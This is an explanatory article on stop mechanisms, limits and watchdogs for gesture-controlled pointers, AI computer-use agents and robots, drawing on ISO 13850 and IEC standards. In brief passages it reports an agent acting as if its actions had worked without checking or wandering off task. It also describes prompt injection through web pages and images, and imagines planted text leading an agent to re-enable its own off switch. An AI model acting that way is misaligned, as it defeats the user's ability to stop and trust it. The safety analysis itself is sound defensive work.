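# Kill switches and escape hatches for AI systems that control a mouse cursor or a physical machine

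## What it means for software to hold the mouse or a motor

Some programs move a computer's mouse pointer, press its keys or turn a machine's motors. A person may steer such a program with hand movements tracked by a camera, eye movements or brain signals. Or they may only describe a task and leave the clicks to an AI agent, a model that chooses its own next action. People who cannot use a mouse rely on this software, offices automate routine work with it, and robots normally use it to drive their wheels. When any of these programs goes wrong, somebody has to take back control.

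On an ordinary computer, a user can usually stop a misbehaving program by moving the pointer to its window and closing it. The manual for PyAutoGUI, a Python library for automating the mouse and keyboard, warns that this is hard to do when the program is moving the pointer itself. It compares a runaway script to the enchanted brooms in the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which keep filling the bath after it is full. The library therefore includes a fail-safe that is on by default.

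The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the same fable in a 1960 essay on automation, excerpted in the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*. He worried about speed. According to a 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, he argued that people may in theory be able to control their machines, but this control means little if it comes too late.

### From command to effect

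*MediaPipe Hands* (Zhang, Bazarevsky et al., 2020) describes the Google hand tracker that many gesture-controlled mouse programs use. A palm detector finds the hand in a camera frame, and a second model takes the cropped hand and outputs 21 landmarks, such as knuckles and fingertips, each with a horizontal position, a vertical position and a relative depth. On the phones tested, the standard version of the second model took between 5 and 16 milliseconds per frame. This model also outputs the probability that a hand is present. To save time, the palm detector runs only on the first frame and when that probability falls below a threshold, which means the tracker has lost the hand. Otherwise, the previous frame's landmarks determine where to crop the next one.

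*Replace Your Mouse with Your Hand! HandMouse* (Wang and Xie, 2024) describes how to turn hand landmarks into pointer movement and clicks. The pointer follows the tip of the index finger, and sticking out the thumb clicks. The user works inside a small operating area, which the software stretches to fill the screen so that moving the wrist is enough. If the area is 320 camera pixels wide and the screen is 1,920 pixels wide, one pixel of finger movement becomes six pixels of pointer movement, and the hand's tremor is magnified by the same factor.

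A stretched coordinate can also land outside the screen. Wang and Xie deal with this by *clamping*, which means forcing a commanded value into an allowed range. For a screen of width W the rule amounts to

x′ = min(max(x, 0), W)

so that a computed position of −40 becomes 0. Against tremor they use smoothing. In each frame the pointer covers only a fraction a of the distance to the finger:

new position = old position + a × (finger position − old position), with 0 < a ≤ 1.

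When the fraction a is small, the pointer is steady but trails behind the hand. Casiez, Roussel and Vogel (2012), in *1€ Filter*, had to set a to 0.11 to match the steadiness of their reference filter, and this caused noticeable lag. They conclude from earlier experiments that lag should stay under 60 milliseconds. In one of those experiments, mouse movements took 16% longer with 75 milliseconds of lag and up to 64% longer with 225 milliseconds. Their own filter partly avoids this lag by smoothing heavily when the hand moves slowly and lightly when it moves fast. Lag affects recovery as well as comfort, because the pointer keeps moving the wrong way for a moment after the hand has turned back.

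The last step is *input injection*, in which software sends mouse or keyboard events that the operating system treats like a person's own. On Windows, a program can do this with SendInput, which Microsoft documents in *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. It can, for instance, press Windows+D to show the desktop. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), a post on the company's developer blog, describes the function as a back door into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use. Events sent in one call enter the input stream as a block, so the user's key presses cannot come between them. However, a program may inject input only into programs with an equal or lower integrity level, the rank that Windows gives each running program.

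Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting its Claude models operate a desktop, describes how an AI agent clicks. The developer's application sends the model a screenshot, and the model answers with an action, such as a left click at position (512, 742). The application converts that position to real screen coordinates, performs the click, and sends back a new screenshot. The loop runs until the model requests no further action or reaches a cap on the number of rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's example. Because the model never controls the pointer directly, the application is a natural place to refuse an action. Anthropic also calls for a sandbox, a virtual machine or container with its own virtual display. An agent kept there can't move the person's real mouse; it can do so only if a developer runs it on the desktop that the person is using.

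In a robot the chain ends in metal. ROS 2's *diff_drive_controller*, a component of a widely used open-source robotics system, drives a robot that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It receives a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. With wheels of radius r a distance b apart, the textbook conversion is

left wheel speed = (v − ωb/2) / r, right wheel speed = (v + ωb/2) / r.

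A robot's motors turn its wheels, sensors on the wheels measure the movement, and the controller uses their readings to estimate the robot's position. A motor is an *actuator*, the part that produces an effect in the world. By extension, the word covers the system pointer, since a click can send money or delete a file.

### Streams of commands and single commands

The gesture mouse and the robot are under *continuous control*, which means they receive many position or speed commands every second. The agent's click is a single command, so a person can approve or refuse it before it happens. Nobody can approve thirty pointer positions a second, so continuous control has no natural point at which to ask for approval.

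Agents can also send several commands at once or hold an input continuously. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because one reply can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action. The model can also press the mouse button in one action and release it in another, or hold a key down for up to 300 seconds, during which its input is as continuous as the gesture mouse's.

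Errors build up differently in a stream of commands than in an agent's sequence of actions. If each command in the stream sets a position, a bad frame does limited harm because the next good frame puts the pointer back where it belongs. Errors in speed commands don't correct themselves this way. A robot that drifts sideways at 5 centimetres a second is half a metre off after ten seconds, even if no single command looked alarming. An agent's actions can depend on the ones before them. Typed text goes into whatever field the preceding click selected, so one misplaced click can turn a harmless sentence into a command somewhere else. Anthropic instructs developers to abandon the rest of a batch of actions once one fails. This helps when a click fails outright, but less when it succeeds in the wrong place, and Anthropic concedes that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without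 checking the result.

A stream of commands can break off and leave an action unfinished. A mouse click consists of a press and a release, and the button counts as down until the release arrives. In Wang and Xie's program, the user drags a file by holding the thumb out for half a second to start a press, then pulling it in to end the press. If the hand leaves the camera's view during a drag, MediaPipe's presence score may fall, but the button stays down unless the programmer has made a lost hand count as a release.

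Operating systems have faced this problem with ordinary keyboards. When a device disconnects, the copy of the Linux input code that Android publishes simulates the release of all its pressed keys, so that none remains "stuck". *Input*, a change to the Linux kernel by Neukum, does the same when a computer wakes from sleep, because the kernel cannot detect whether the user let go of a key in the meantime, and the key might otherwise start repeating. Both remedies need a trigger that the operating system can detect. Neither applies when a camera program loses track of a hand, because the program is still running and connected.

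A motor's equivalent of the stuck button is the last speed command, which stays in effect until something replaces it. The usual protection is a *watchdog*, a timer that stops the system when fresh, valid signals stop arriving. In ROS 2, the wheel controller treats a speed command as stale after half a second by default and then, according to the ROS changelog, sets the speed to zero. This kind of timer does not catch a program stuck in a loop that keeps sending the same wrong speed, because each repetition counts as a fresh command.

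### The stop, the limit and default-off

Designers have three safeguards against unwanted control by software. A stop ends it, a limit restricts how far it can go before then, and a default-off setting keeps the software from taking control until someone asks it to.

A *kill switch*, or emergency stop, is a control that ends the system's power to act with a single human action and keeps it ended until a person resets it (machine-safety standards have a more formal definition). The red button on a factory machine, for example, stays in until somebody twists or pulls it out. This makes it a *latched stop*, one that persists after the trigger is released. A gesture program that pauses only while the user holds down Escape has no latched stop, because the pointer starts moving again when the user releases the key. How well a stop works also depends on its *stop latency*, the time from the start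 of the unwanted action to its end, including the person's reaction time. If the user takes 0.8 seconds to notice and press the key and the software takes another 0.1 to halt, the latency is 0.9 seconds. Most of that is the user's reaction time, so a faster computer would barely reduce it.

An *escape hatch* is any way for a person to regain control without relying on the program that holds it. Windows lets a program block all mouse and keyboard input, but Microsoft documents two ways the block can end: the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, or the part of the program that blocked the input exits unexpectedly. The keystroke is not a kill switch, since it gives the user the keyboard back but leaves the program running. A stop button that the program draws in its own window is a kill switch that may end everything with one click, but it isn't an escape hatch because it works only if the program can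 still process the click.

An *enabling device*, also called a dead-man's switch, allows motion only while a person holds a control, such as a trigger on a robot's handset. Letting go stops the machine. A gesture mouse is similar if the pointer moves only while the user's index finger is raised. But it relies on tracking software to detect the finger, so a tracking fault can keep the pointer moving after the finger is lowered.

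Whatever triggers it, a stop has to leave the system in a *safe state*. Cutting the power is unsafe for some machines, because an arm holding a heavy part overhead may drop it. A mouse pointer has a smaller version of this problem. Switching off the camera leaves a held mouse button pressed, so a stop should release it, but releasing it in the middle of a drag drops the file into whatever folder is under the pointer.

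Software can enforce a limit by clamping, which alters an out-of-range command to fit and carries it out, or by rejection, which discards the command. Anthropic's sample code, for example, rejects any click outside a 1,024 by 768 display. Clamping is harmless enough for pointer movement, but a clamped click still lands on whatever is at the edge of the screen, so rejection seems better for clicks. The ROS 2 wheel controller has settings for maximum speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but all of them are empty by default, so a robot has software limits only if its builder fills them in. A limit also restricts only the quantity it applies to, so a check on screen position still allows a click on "Delete all".

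*Default-off, opt-in* means that a function does nothing after installation until a person deliberately enables it. A webcam mouse built this way does not respond to hands in front of the camera until its user turns it on. Anthropic asks developers to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent before enabling computer use in a product. But once a developer has added the computer use tool, all 17 of its actions are available unless the developer removes some. A description of software as "off by default" therefore needs to specify what is off and for whom.

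### Accident, malfunction and attack

One cause of unwanted control is accident, in which every part works as designed but the result is not what anyone meant. For example, someone using a gesture mouse gestures to a colleague, the thumb comes out, and the software clicks. This is a *false activation*, a command carried out although the person intended none. To make such errors rarer, Wang and Xie accept a new gesture only when it appears in three consecutive frames, and keep the previous result until then. The same rule delays a genuine release by those frames. Accuracy figures do not establish how often false activations occur. Wang and Xie credit MediaPipe with an overall recognition accuracy of 95.7%, but in the paper by Zhang and colleagues that number is the average precision of the palm detector alone, which does not measure what the person meant by the gesture.

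A malfunction is a fault in a part or a setting. The ROS 2 controller, for example, depends on a correct wheel radius. If someone enters a radius of 2 centimetres for a wheel whose radius is 4, the robot drives at twice the commanded speed. The controller's feedback will not reveal the error, since it estimates distance travelled using the same wrong radius. A speed limit in the controller is off by the same factor, but a stop that cuts the motor's power does not depend on the radius.

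Accidents and malfunctions are harder to tell apart with AI agents. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's account of its first release of the ability, reports that Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session, Claude broke off a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The fault, if that is the word, lay in the model's choice of action, since the mouse control itself had worked. Anthropic also notes that the model works from a "flipbook" of screenshots and can miss brief events, so it may act on a screen that has since changed.

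An attack is deliberate, and the typical one on agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or an image and the model follows them instead of the user's. Anthropic has trained its models to resist this and scans screenshots for it, but still advises keeping sensitive data and actions away from the agent. The company also worries about users who deliberately give an agent harmful work. A stop button controlled by the user doesn't protect against this, because the user doesn't want to press it.

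A kill switch that acts outside the program stops an accident, a malfunction or a prompt injection equally well, and the person using it doesn't have to work out which one is happening. But an attacker can also target the safeguard itself. A flaw is *security-relevant* if it affects whether an unauthorized person could cause, widen or prolong the system's control. For example, if an agent's off switch is a checkbox on the desktop it operates, planted text can get the agent to click the checkbox and turn itself back on, so an off switch that software can reset is a weak safeguard.

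## What calculation shows about delay, limits and false triggers

Before building a safeguard, designers can calculate how many commands get through before a stop, what a limit catches, how often software acts unprompted, and how much a second stop adds. The four calculations below are illustrations that mostly use assumed round numbers, so the way each result changes with its inputs matters more than the result itself.

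### Commands that get through before a stop

Suppose a gesture mouse goes wrong while its user is watching. The user has to notice, then reach for the stop, and the software has to detect the stop and halt the pointer. If the program sends commands at a steady rate all this time, and all of them are unwanted, then

unwanted commands = command rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time to detect it + time to halt).

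Take 30 updates a second, with 0.7 seconds to notice, 0.5 to reach the control, 0.1 to detect it and 0.2 to halt. That makes 1.5 seconds in all, and 45 updates get through. (Only experiments can say how long people really take.)

A better switch shortens the last three terms. If the key is already under the user's finger, reaching it might take 0.1 seconds, and good software could detect the press and halt within a single frame. About 25 updates would then get through. Even a perfect switch would let 21 through, because the user still needs 0.7 seconds to notice the problem. Only slowing the command rate or limiting what the commands can do would offset that delay.

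A slower update rate helps only if each command does no more than before. At ten updates a second, 15 commands get through in 1.5 seconds instead of 45, but if each step is three times as large, the pointer moves just as far. Under continuous control, speed multiplied by latency is therefore a more useful measure than the number of commands. A pointer moving at 400 pixels a second travels 600 pixels in 1.5 seconds, whatever the update rate.

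Robots also need room to brake. A robot moving at 1 metre a second covers 1.3 metres before its brakes engage if noticing, reaching and detecting take 1.3 seconds. Braking distance is v²/2d for speed v and deceleration d, so slowing at 2 m/s² takes another 0.25 metres, for a total of 1.55 metres. At half the speed, the total is 0.71 metres. The deceleration limit in ROS 2's wheel controller can lengthen the braking distance. If a builder sets it to 0.5 m/s² to protect a fragile load, and the stop command passes through the same limiter, braking from 1 metre a second takes 1 metre.

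An on-screen stop button can take the longest to reach if the user has to click it with the gesture mouse. Wang and Xie timed experienced users clicking squares of various sizes. For a 12-millimetre square, the median time was 1.0 seconds with a physical mouse and 3.0 seconds with the gesture mouse, and the slowest gesture click took 18.5 seconds. At 30 updates a second, the median gesture click lasts about 90 updates and the slowest 555. The pointer was working properly in these tests, so a user trying to stop a runaway pointer would presumably take longer.

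Software can add hidden delays to the last two terms. If the stop is itself a gesture, and the program accepts a gesture only after three identical frames, detection takes about a tenth of a second. Smoothing can add more. With the heavy setting that Casiez and colleagues tried, the pointer covers 11% of the remaining distance each frame. If its target freezes, the pointer takes 26 frames, or nearly 0.9 seconds, to get 95% of the way there. A stop should therefore block pointer events after the smoothing and discard any queued commands.

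The user triggers PyAutoGUI's fail-safe by pushing the pointer into any corner of the primary monitor, and the library checks for this whenever a script calls one of its functions. It also pauses for a tenth of a second after each call, so a script can make at most about ten calls a second, or 15 during a stop that takes 1.5 seconds. Cutting the pause to a hundredth of a second raises the limit to 150 calls in the same 1.5 seconds. If the script moves the pointer with every call, the shorter pause also makes the corner harder to reach, because the user has to get there between two calls.

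An AI agent that acts once every three seconds performs half an action, on average, in 1.5 seconds, compared with 45 updates from the gesture mouse. This figure understates the agent's risk because the formula leaves out the first wrong action, which alerted the user and may have deleted a file. The formula also applies only when somebody is watching. If the user leaves the room for ten minutes, the agent performs 200 actions and the gesture mouse sends 18,000 updates.

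### Keeping the pointer in range

A limit works without anyone having to notice a problem. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, pixels are numbered from 0, so the clamp is

x′ = max(0, min(x, 1919)), y′ = max(0, min(y, 1079)).

A target of (2,300, 500) becomes (1,919, 500). The upper bound for x has to be the width minus one, but Wang and Xie's version allows x to equal the full width. On a single Windows monitor this does little harm, because the system also moves out-of-range coordinates back into the permitted rectangle, according to Microsoft's *SetCursorPos function (winuser.h)*. But with a second monitor on the right, x = 1,920 is that monitor's first column, so the pointer crosses onto it.

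The formula assumes a single screen whose top left corner is (0, 0). Microsoft's *The Virtual Screen* explains that Windows puts this origin on the primary monitor, so a monitor to its left has negative coordinates, and that all applications should be able to handle them. MDN's *Multi-screen origin* describes the same convention for operating systems in general. If the clamp's lower bound is 0, a click meant for the left monitor lands on the left edge of the primary one. Programmers have long made a similar mistake by clipping windows to the primary monitor's size, which a comment in Microsoft's *Positioning Objects on a Multiple Display Setup* calls the most common problem that applications have with multiple monitors.

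Monitors of different sizes cause another problem. If a 1,280 × 720 monitor sits to the left of the 1,920 × 1,080 one, with their top edges level, the rectangle that encloses both is 3,200 × 1,080, but 13% of it lies below the smaller monitor, where there is no screen. Clamping coordinates to the enclosing rectangle does not correct a target in that strip. Windows keeps the cursor within the monitors, as Microsoft's *About Multiple Display Monitors* notes, so the pointer ends up somewhere the program did not calculate, and the next click goes there. It is safer to clamp pointer movements to the nearest monitor and to reject clicks that fall outside every monitor. libinput's *ei_device*, part of a Linux protocol for emulated input, takes a similar approach. The desktop declares one or more rectangular regions, and a program may send events only for points inside them.

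Clamping can also trigger a stop by accident. If a hand moves too far right and too far down, the clamp puts the pointer at (1,919, 1,079), the bottom right corner. In a PyAutoGUI script, the next call then triggers the fail-safe. This isn't dangerous, but if it happens ten times a day, the user may well turn the fail-safe off, which takes one line of code. Clamping to a range one pixel smaller on every side keeps the program out of the corners, while a person with a physical mouse can still reach them. Someone who has only the gesture mouse can't, and needs a different way to stop the program.

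The worst trap is an invalid number. NaN, short for "not a number", is the value that floating-point arithmetic gives for a calculation with no answer, such as zero divided by zero. A gesture program might produce one if it scales movement by the size of the hand and that size drops to zero when the hand disappears. Any comparison of the form "is NaN smaller than 5?" comes out false, so a clamp, which consists of such comparisons, does not work on it. Belopolsky (2011), in *Issue11986*, a report to the bug tracker of the programming language Python, showed that min(nan, 5) returns NaN there while min(5, nan) returns 5. Python keeps the first value unless a later one compares as smaller, and max works the same way. Three versions of the clamp that agree on every ordinary number therefore disagree on NaN:

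| How the programmer writes the clamp | Result when x is NaN |
|---|---|
| max(0, min(x, 1919)) | 0 |
| max(0, min(1919, x)) | 1919 |
| max(min(x, 1919), 0) | NaN |

The first version sends the pointer to the left edge and the second sends it to the right edge, and both results look like ordinary coordinates. The third passes the NaN on, and the program may crash when it converts the value to a whole number of pixels, perhaps with a mouse button still down.

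Belopolsky thought it was hard to justify a result that depends on the order of the arguments. Raymond Hettinger, another Python developer, replied that the results of min and max aren't guaranteed for values without a complete ordering, and closed the report as "not a bug". In the discussion, Belopolsky quoted William Kahan, an authority on floating-point arithmetic, who saw good reasons for max to ignore NaN and return the other number, whatever the order. If both functions ignored NaN, Python would be consistent, but all three versions would return 1,919 and the pointer would jump to the right edge every time.

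Ruby, another programming language, raises an error when a program clamps NaN. One user complained that the message was confusing, but for a pointer an error is better than a plausible but wrong coordinate. Before clamping, a program should therefore check every coordinate and discard the whole frame if any is NaN or infinite, since a clamp turns infinity into 1,919. Robots need the same check on speeds. ROS's *diff_drive_nan_test.cpp File Reference* lists dedicated NaN tests for the older ROS wheel controller. Its successor in ROS 2 stores an unset speed limit as NaN, so NaN means "no limit" in the settings but would be an error in a command.

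A position clamp doesn't limit speed, so the pointer can still jump from one edge of the screen to the other in a single frame. A speed limit caps each step at the maximum speed times the time since the last frame. At 300 pixels a second, this is 10 pixels per frame, and a runaway pointer covers at most 450 pixels in 1.5 seconds. But crossing the screen on purpose then takes 6.4 seconds, which few people would tolerate. Raising the limit to 1,500 pixels a second cuts the crossing to 1.3 seconds, but a runaway pointer can then cross just as fast. The programmer also has to cap the elapsed time used in this calculation. Otherwise, after the tracker has lost the hand for four seconds, even the slower setting would allow a jump of 1,200 pixels.

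A click can still be unsafe within these limits. A "Delete" button of 100 × 30 pixels covers 3,000 of the screen's 2,073,600 pixels, and all 3,000 are in range. A click at a random point would hit the button about once in 690 tries. People leave the pointer near controls they have just used or are about to use, so its position isn't random in practice. A speed limit can't prevent a wrong click, since a click requires no movement. A check on the action itself, such as asking the user to confirm a deletion, does help.

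### How often the software acts on its own

At 30 frames a second, a gesture mouse processes 864,000 frames in an eight-hour day. Even if a misreading triggered a false click in only 0.01% of those frames (an assumed rate, not a measured one), the program would make about 86 false clicks a day, or one every five or six minutes. If they landed at random points on the screen, the chance that at least one hit the "Delete" button would be about 12%. Getting down to one false click a day would require an error rate of about one frame in 864,000.

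The usual remedy is to require the same gesture in several frames in a row. If misreadings were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, and a user would wait more than 3,000 years for a false click. But Wang and Xie note that MediaPipe's accuracy drops in poor light or when the background resembles the hand in colour. Both conditions last longer than one frame, a thirtieth of a second, so real misreadings are unlikely to be independent. Their rule of three identical frames should work well against single stray misreadings, but it doesn't account for misreadings that persist across frames.

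Suppose each misread frame has a probability q of being followed by another with the same error. A false click then requires the error to persist for two more frames, so the daily number of false clicks is 86 × q². That leaves about 22 a day if q is 0.5 and about 70 if q is 0.9, in which case the rule has removed fewer than a fifth of them. With q at 0.9, the program would have to require 44 identical frames to get below one false click a day, and the user would have to hold every genuine gesture for a second and a half.

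Some of these errors would cause a drag, which is worse than a click, because Wang and Xie's program starts a drag when the thumb is held out for half a second (15 frames). If q is 0.9, about 20 of the 86 misreadings would last that long, and each would grab whatever was under the pointer.

The model is crude, since q surely varies with the lighting and the user. It also leaves out hand movements the user didn't mean as commands. A wave to a colleague may last a full second, so requiring a longer run of frames does very little to filter it out. The wave does less harm if the mouse is off or the user has to do something deliberate before gestures count.

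### What a second stop adds

Suppose a stop fails once in every 100 times someone tries to use it. If a second stop is equally reliable and the two fail independently, they fail together once in every 10,000 attempts. But two stops often share a weakness. For example, an on-screen stop button and a stop gesture both depend on the same program, so neither works if that program freezes.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, present the most widely used way of estimating it, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model splits the failures of each stop into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both stops at once, and the rest are independent. If each stop fails with probability p, then

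probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part 0.000081. Together they make about one failure in 925 demands, more than ten times as many as the independent estimate. The result depends heavily on β:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both stops fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 demands |
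| 10% | 925 demands |
| 30% | 328 demands |
| 100% | 100 demands |

In the last row, the two stops can fail only together, so the second adds nothing. Adding a third stop of the same kind doesn't help much either. With β at 10%, the estimate improves only from one failure in 925 to one in 999, because in the model a shared cause disables every stop. That assumption is pessimistic for a cause that would spare one of the three.

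Estimating β is the hard part. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a checklist of 37 questions. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the decision logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the parts that carry out the decision. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary and are unexplained. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values as high as 30%. Neither checklist gives the right value for two hotkeys in a webcam program, but such hotkeys have most of the warning signs that Rausand and Lundteigen list, including shared software, hardware, design and location.

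The simple formula is also slightly too optimistic about stops that people test only from time to time. A stop is most likely to have a hidden fault just before its next test, and if people test both stops on the same day, both reach that point together. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula averages over the whole interval between tests:

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2,

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and τ the time between tests. For one stop to fail once in 100 demands on average, λτ has to be 0.02. Two independent stops then fail together once in 7,500 demands, and two with a β of 10% about once in 900. The standard's own version, which *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces, adds terms for repair time and for faults that the system detects by itself. It still has a separate shared-cause term, which does not shrink when a designer adds more of the same equipment.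 More frequent testing does shrink it, and so does a second stop that works differently, such as a switch that cuts a motor's power next to a button in the software.

Both manual stops also depend on the user, so neither will be used if the user is asleep or looking elsewhere. Adding more buttons would not help, but a watchdog would, because it does not depend on the user.

### Off, armed, active, stopped

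A designer can build these results into a program by giving it four states, each with a short list of ways out.

After installation, and after every restart, the program is *off*. The camera is closed and the program sends no input. It leaves this state only when the user takes a deliberate action, such as flipping a switch, and it then becomes *armed*. An armed program tracks the hand and may show where the pointer would go, but it still sends no input. If the user then holds up an index finger for a set time, the program becomes *active* and starts to move the pointer. Wang and Xie's program has no separate armed state, so once it is running, a raised index finger is enough to move the pointer.

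While *active*, the program discards any frame with an invalid number, then checks that the target is on a real monitor, then applies the speed limit before acting on the frame. When the user lowers the finger, the program releases any held button and returns to *armed*. If the user triggers the stop, the program goes to *stopped*.

When the program enters the stopped state, it should first release every button and key it is holding, then discard the waiting commands, and only then block further input. If it blocks input first, it can no longer send the release. In the bug report *Entering tablet mode leaves keys pressed after keyboard is disabled*, a laptop disabled its built-in keyboard while the Meta key (the Windows key on most keyboards) was down, and the system kept treating the key as pressed, which made an external keyboard impossible to use. A stuck key could likewise block the keystroke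 a person needs to regain control. Neukum (2010), in *question on releasing keys*, named two remedies for keys left stuck after a computer sleeps: check whether the button is still down, or release everything. A gesture program that can no longer detect the hand cannot check, so it has to release everything.

The watchdog runs while the program is active, and it has to judge commands by their age. Suppose an overloaded connection delivers 30 commands a second, each two seconds old. A watchdog that waits for a gap between arrivals never fires, while one that reads time stamps fires at once. The forum post *Twist Stamped for Velocity Commands in NAV2* gives this as a reason for adding time stamps to speed commands in a ROS navigation package, although the package left them off by default when the post appeared. Every channel that can drive the motor needs a watchdog. prinho (2013), a user on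 a robotics forum, described a robot that stopped when commands ceased on one channel but kept driving when they ceased on another, probably because only the first channel had a timeout.

The right length for a timeout depends on what the system does before it expires. With ROS 2's default of half a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels half a metre before the controller intervenes. A gesture pointer stands still when frames stop coming, so its timeout mainly limits how long a button stays down. A very short timeout would interrupt the user whenever the tracker briefly lost the hand. A designer might therefore return the program to the armed state after a timeout and keep the stopped state for deliberate stops and real faults. The timer should run outside the program it monitors, because a freeze would otherwise disable both.

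libinput's protocol puts much of this on the receiving side. A new emulated device starts out paused, and the program that wants to send input cannot resume it; only the desktop can. Pausing releases all held buttons, keys and touches, and the desktop may silently discard anything the program sends while paused. The program therefore doesn't have to cooperate, which makes the pause a possible escape hatch. The protocol has a single paused state, however, so a desktop that wants a latched stop has to keep track of which devices the user stopped and which have simply not started yet.

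Only the user can take the program out of the stopped state, by pressing reset. Reset should put the program in the off state, so that the user has to arm it again. The program should also ignore a raised index finger until it has seen the finger lowered, so that the pointer stays where it is if the tracker is still misreading the hand when the user presses reset.

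## What machine-safety standards and laws require of a stop

The main standard for emergency stops is *Safety of machinery* (2015), which engineers usually cite as ISO 13850. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The standard covers all machines except those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk and those that people hold or operate by hand.

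A committee of experts agreed on these rules, which reflect what engineers think a stop needs, not measurements of how many injuries each rule prevents. The clause on the emergency stop function contains no accident figures and sets no maximum stopping time. The standard has been under periodic review since October 2025, so ISO may change the wording.

ISO 13850 does not cover mouse cursors. Its examples of actuators are motors, solenoids and cylinders. Most of its rules are still useful to programmers, though none of them fits software exactly.

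### The rules of ISO 13850, applied to a pointer

A person has to be able to trigger the stop with a single action. On a computer, one press of a dedicated key would qualify, but a "Pause" menu item would not, since the user has to open the menu and then select the item, possibly with a pointer that is moving out of control. People can also perform a single action by accident. Machine builders can put a protective shroud around the button, but a keyboard has no room for one, and a key such as Escape already has other uses. ISO defines the stop device as manually operated, so someone who steers the pointer by gaze because they cannot move their hands needs some other single action.

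The stop has to be available at all times and override every other function, in every operating mode. A stop inside the gesture program doesn't meet this requirement, because it freezes when the program freezes. On a desktop, the operating system or separate hardware has to provide the stop, so the rule in effect requires an escape hatch as well as a kill switch. However, the override must not impair other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire. A stop that blocks all input on a computer would break this rule, since the user needs the keyboard to repair the damage. The stop should block only the program at fault rather than all injected input, because an on-screen keyboard may depend on injected input.

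Once someone has triggered the stop, it must hold until a person resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must only allow someone to start the machine, not start it. For an AI agent, this rules out an application that restarts itself after a stop and resumes its task. Holding a stop is harder in software than in hardware, because a pushed-in button stays in through a power cut, while a program's "stopped" flag may be lost when the program restarts. Losing the flag does no harm if the program always starts in the off state. The programmer also has to store the flag where an agent cannot change it.

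ISO 13850 describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must never replace other safeguards. In a factory, those are mainly guards and fences. For a pointer, they would be limits on position and speed, a confirmation before deletions and, for an agent, its own virtual machine. These safeguards are needed because the user takes time to react, and only they can make the commands that get through before the stop harmless. A note in the standard adds that the emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. On a computer, the equivalent of that protection is the default-off setting.

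The most demanding rule is that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing the stop. A worker who wonders whether it will drop a load loses time, so the designer has to make the machine stop "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". If the pointer is in the middle of dragging a file, a program could send Escape, which cancels a drag in many file managers, before releasing the button, so the user wouldn't have to worry about where the file lands.

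This rule is much harder to satisfy with an AI agent, because stopping one can leave a task half done, whereas a stopped machine is usually safe. The agent may have moved 40 of 100 files, or cancelled one flight before booking the other. A user who knows this will reasonably hesitate to stop it. A log with an undo function would remove some of the reasons to hesitate, though it couldn't undo everything, such as a sent email.

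Another clause covers the span of control, ISO's term for the part of the machinery that a given stop device acts on. This is normally the whole machine. Designers may divide it where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which button stops what. The same problem arises on a computer when a gesture mouse and an AI agent run at the same time. If the stop key halts only the gesture mouse, the user may press it, see the pointer keep moving, and conclude that the key is broken.

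### Three ways to remove power

A stop can cut a motor's power at once or use that power to brake. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories on this basis. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a mouse cursor, which the standard does not cover.

| Category | What happens to the power | Robot arm | Pointer |
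|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Brakes clamp the joints wherever they are | The operating system cuts off the program's input at once |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows down under control, then loses power | The program releases held buttons, then loses the ability to send input |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | The arm holds its position with its motors | The program sends nothing but could resume at any moment |

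An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the motors powered and a fault could set them moving again. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

A machine can stop sooner if its motors brake it before the power is cut. Suppose a cart with no mechanical brake is moving at 1 metre a second. If the power is cut immediately (category 0) and friction slows the cart at 0.5 m/s², it rolls for two seconds and covers a metre. If its motors first brake it at 2 m/s² (category 1), it stops in half a second and a quarter of a metre. Category 1 is therefore better for this cart unless the motor control has failed, in which case category 0 is better because it doesn't depend on the controller.

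The same choice arises with a gesture mouse. Killing the program at once may leave a mouse button held down, but an orderly shutdown can fail if the program has frozen. The pause in libei, the Linux system for emulated input, avoids both problems because the desktop releases the held buttons itself.

### Why an enabling device has three positions

An enabling device with only two positions, held and released, stops the machine if a frightened person lets go. But the machine would keep moving if the person clenched their hand instead, as some people do when startled, or if an electric shock made their muscles contract, as it can.

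Robot makers therefore put a three-position switch on the handsets people use to program a robot from close by. The switch permits motion only when it is pressed halfway. Letting go and clenching both stop the robot, so the designer doesn't need to know which reaction is more common. When the person loosens their grip after a full squeeze, the switch passes back through the middle position. It must not permit motion again until the person has released it completely and pressed it halfway.

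The device only permits motion, and a separate command has to start it. It can't replace the emergency stop because it doesn't latch, so the next half-press permits motion again.

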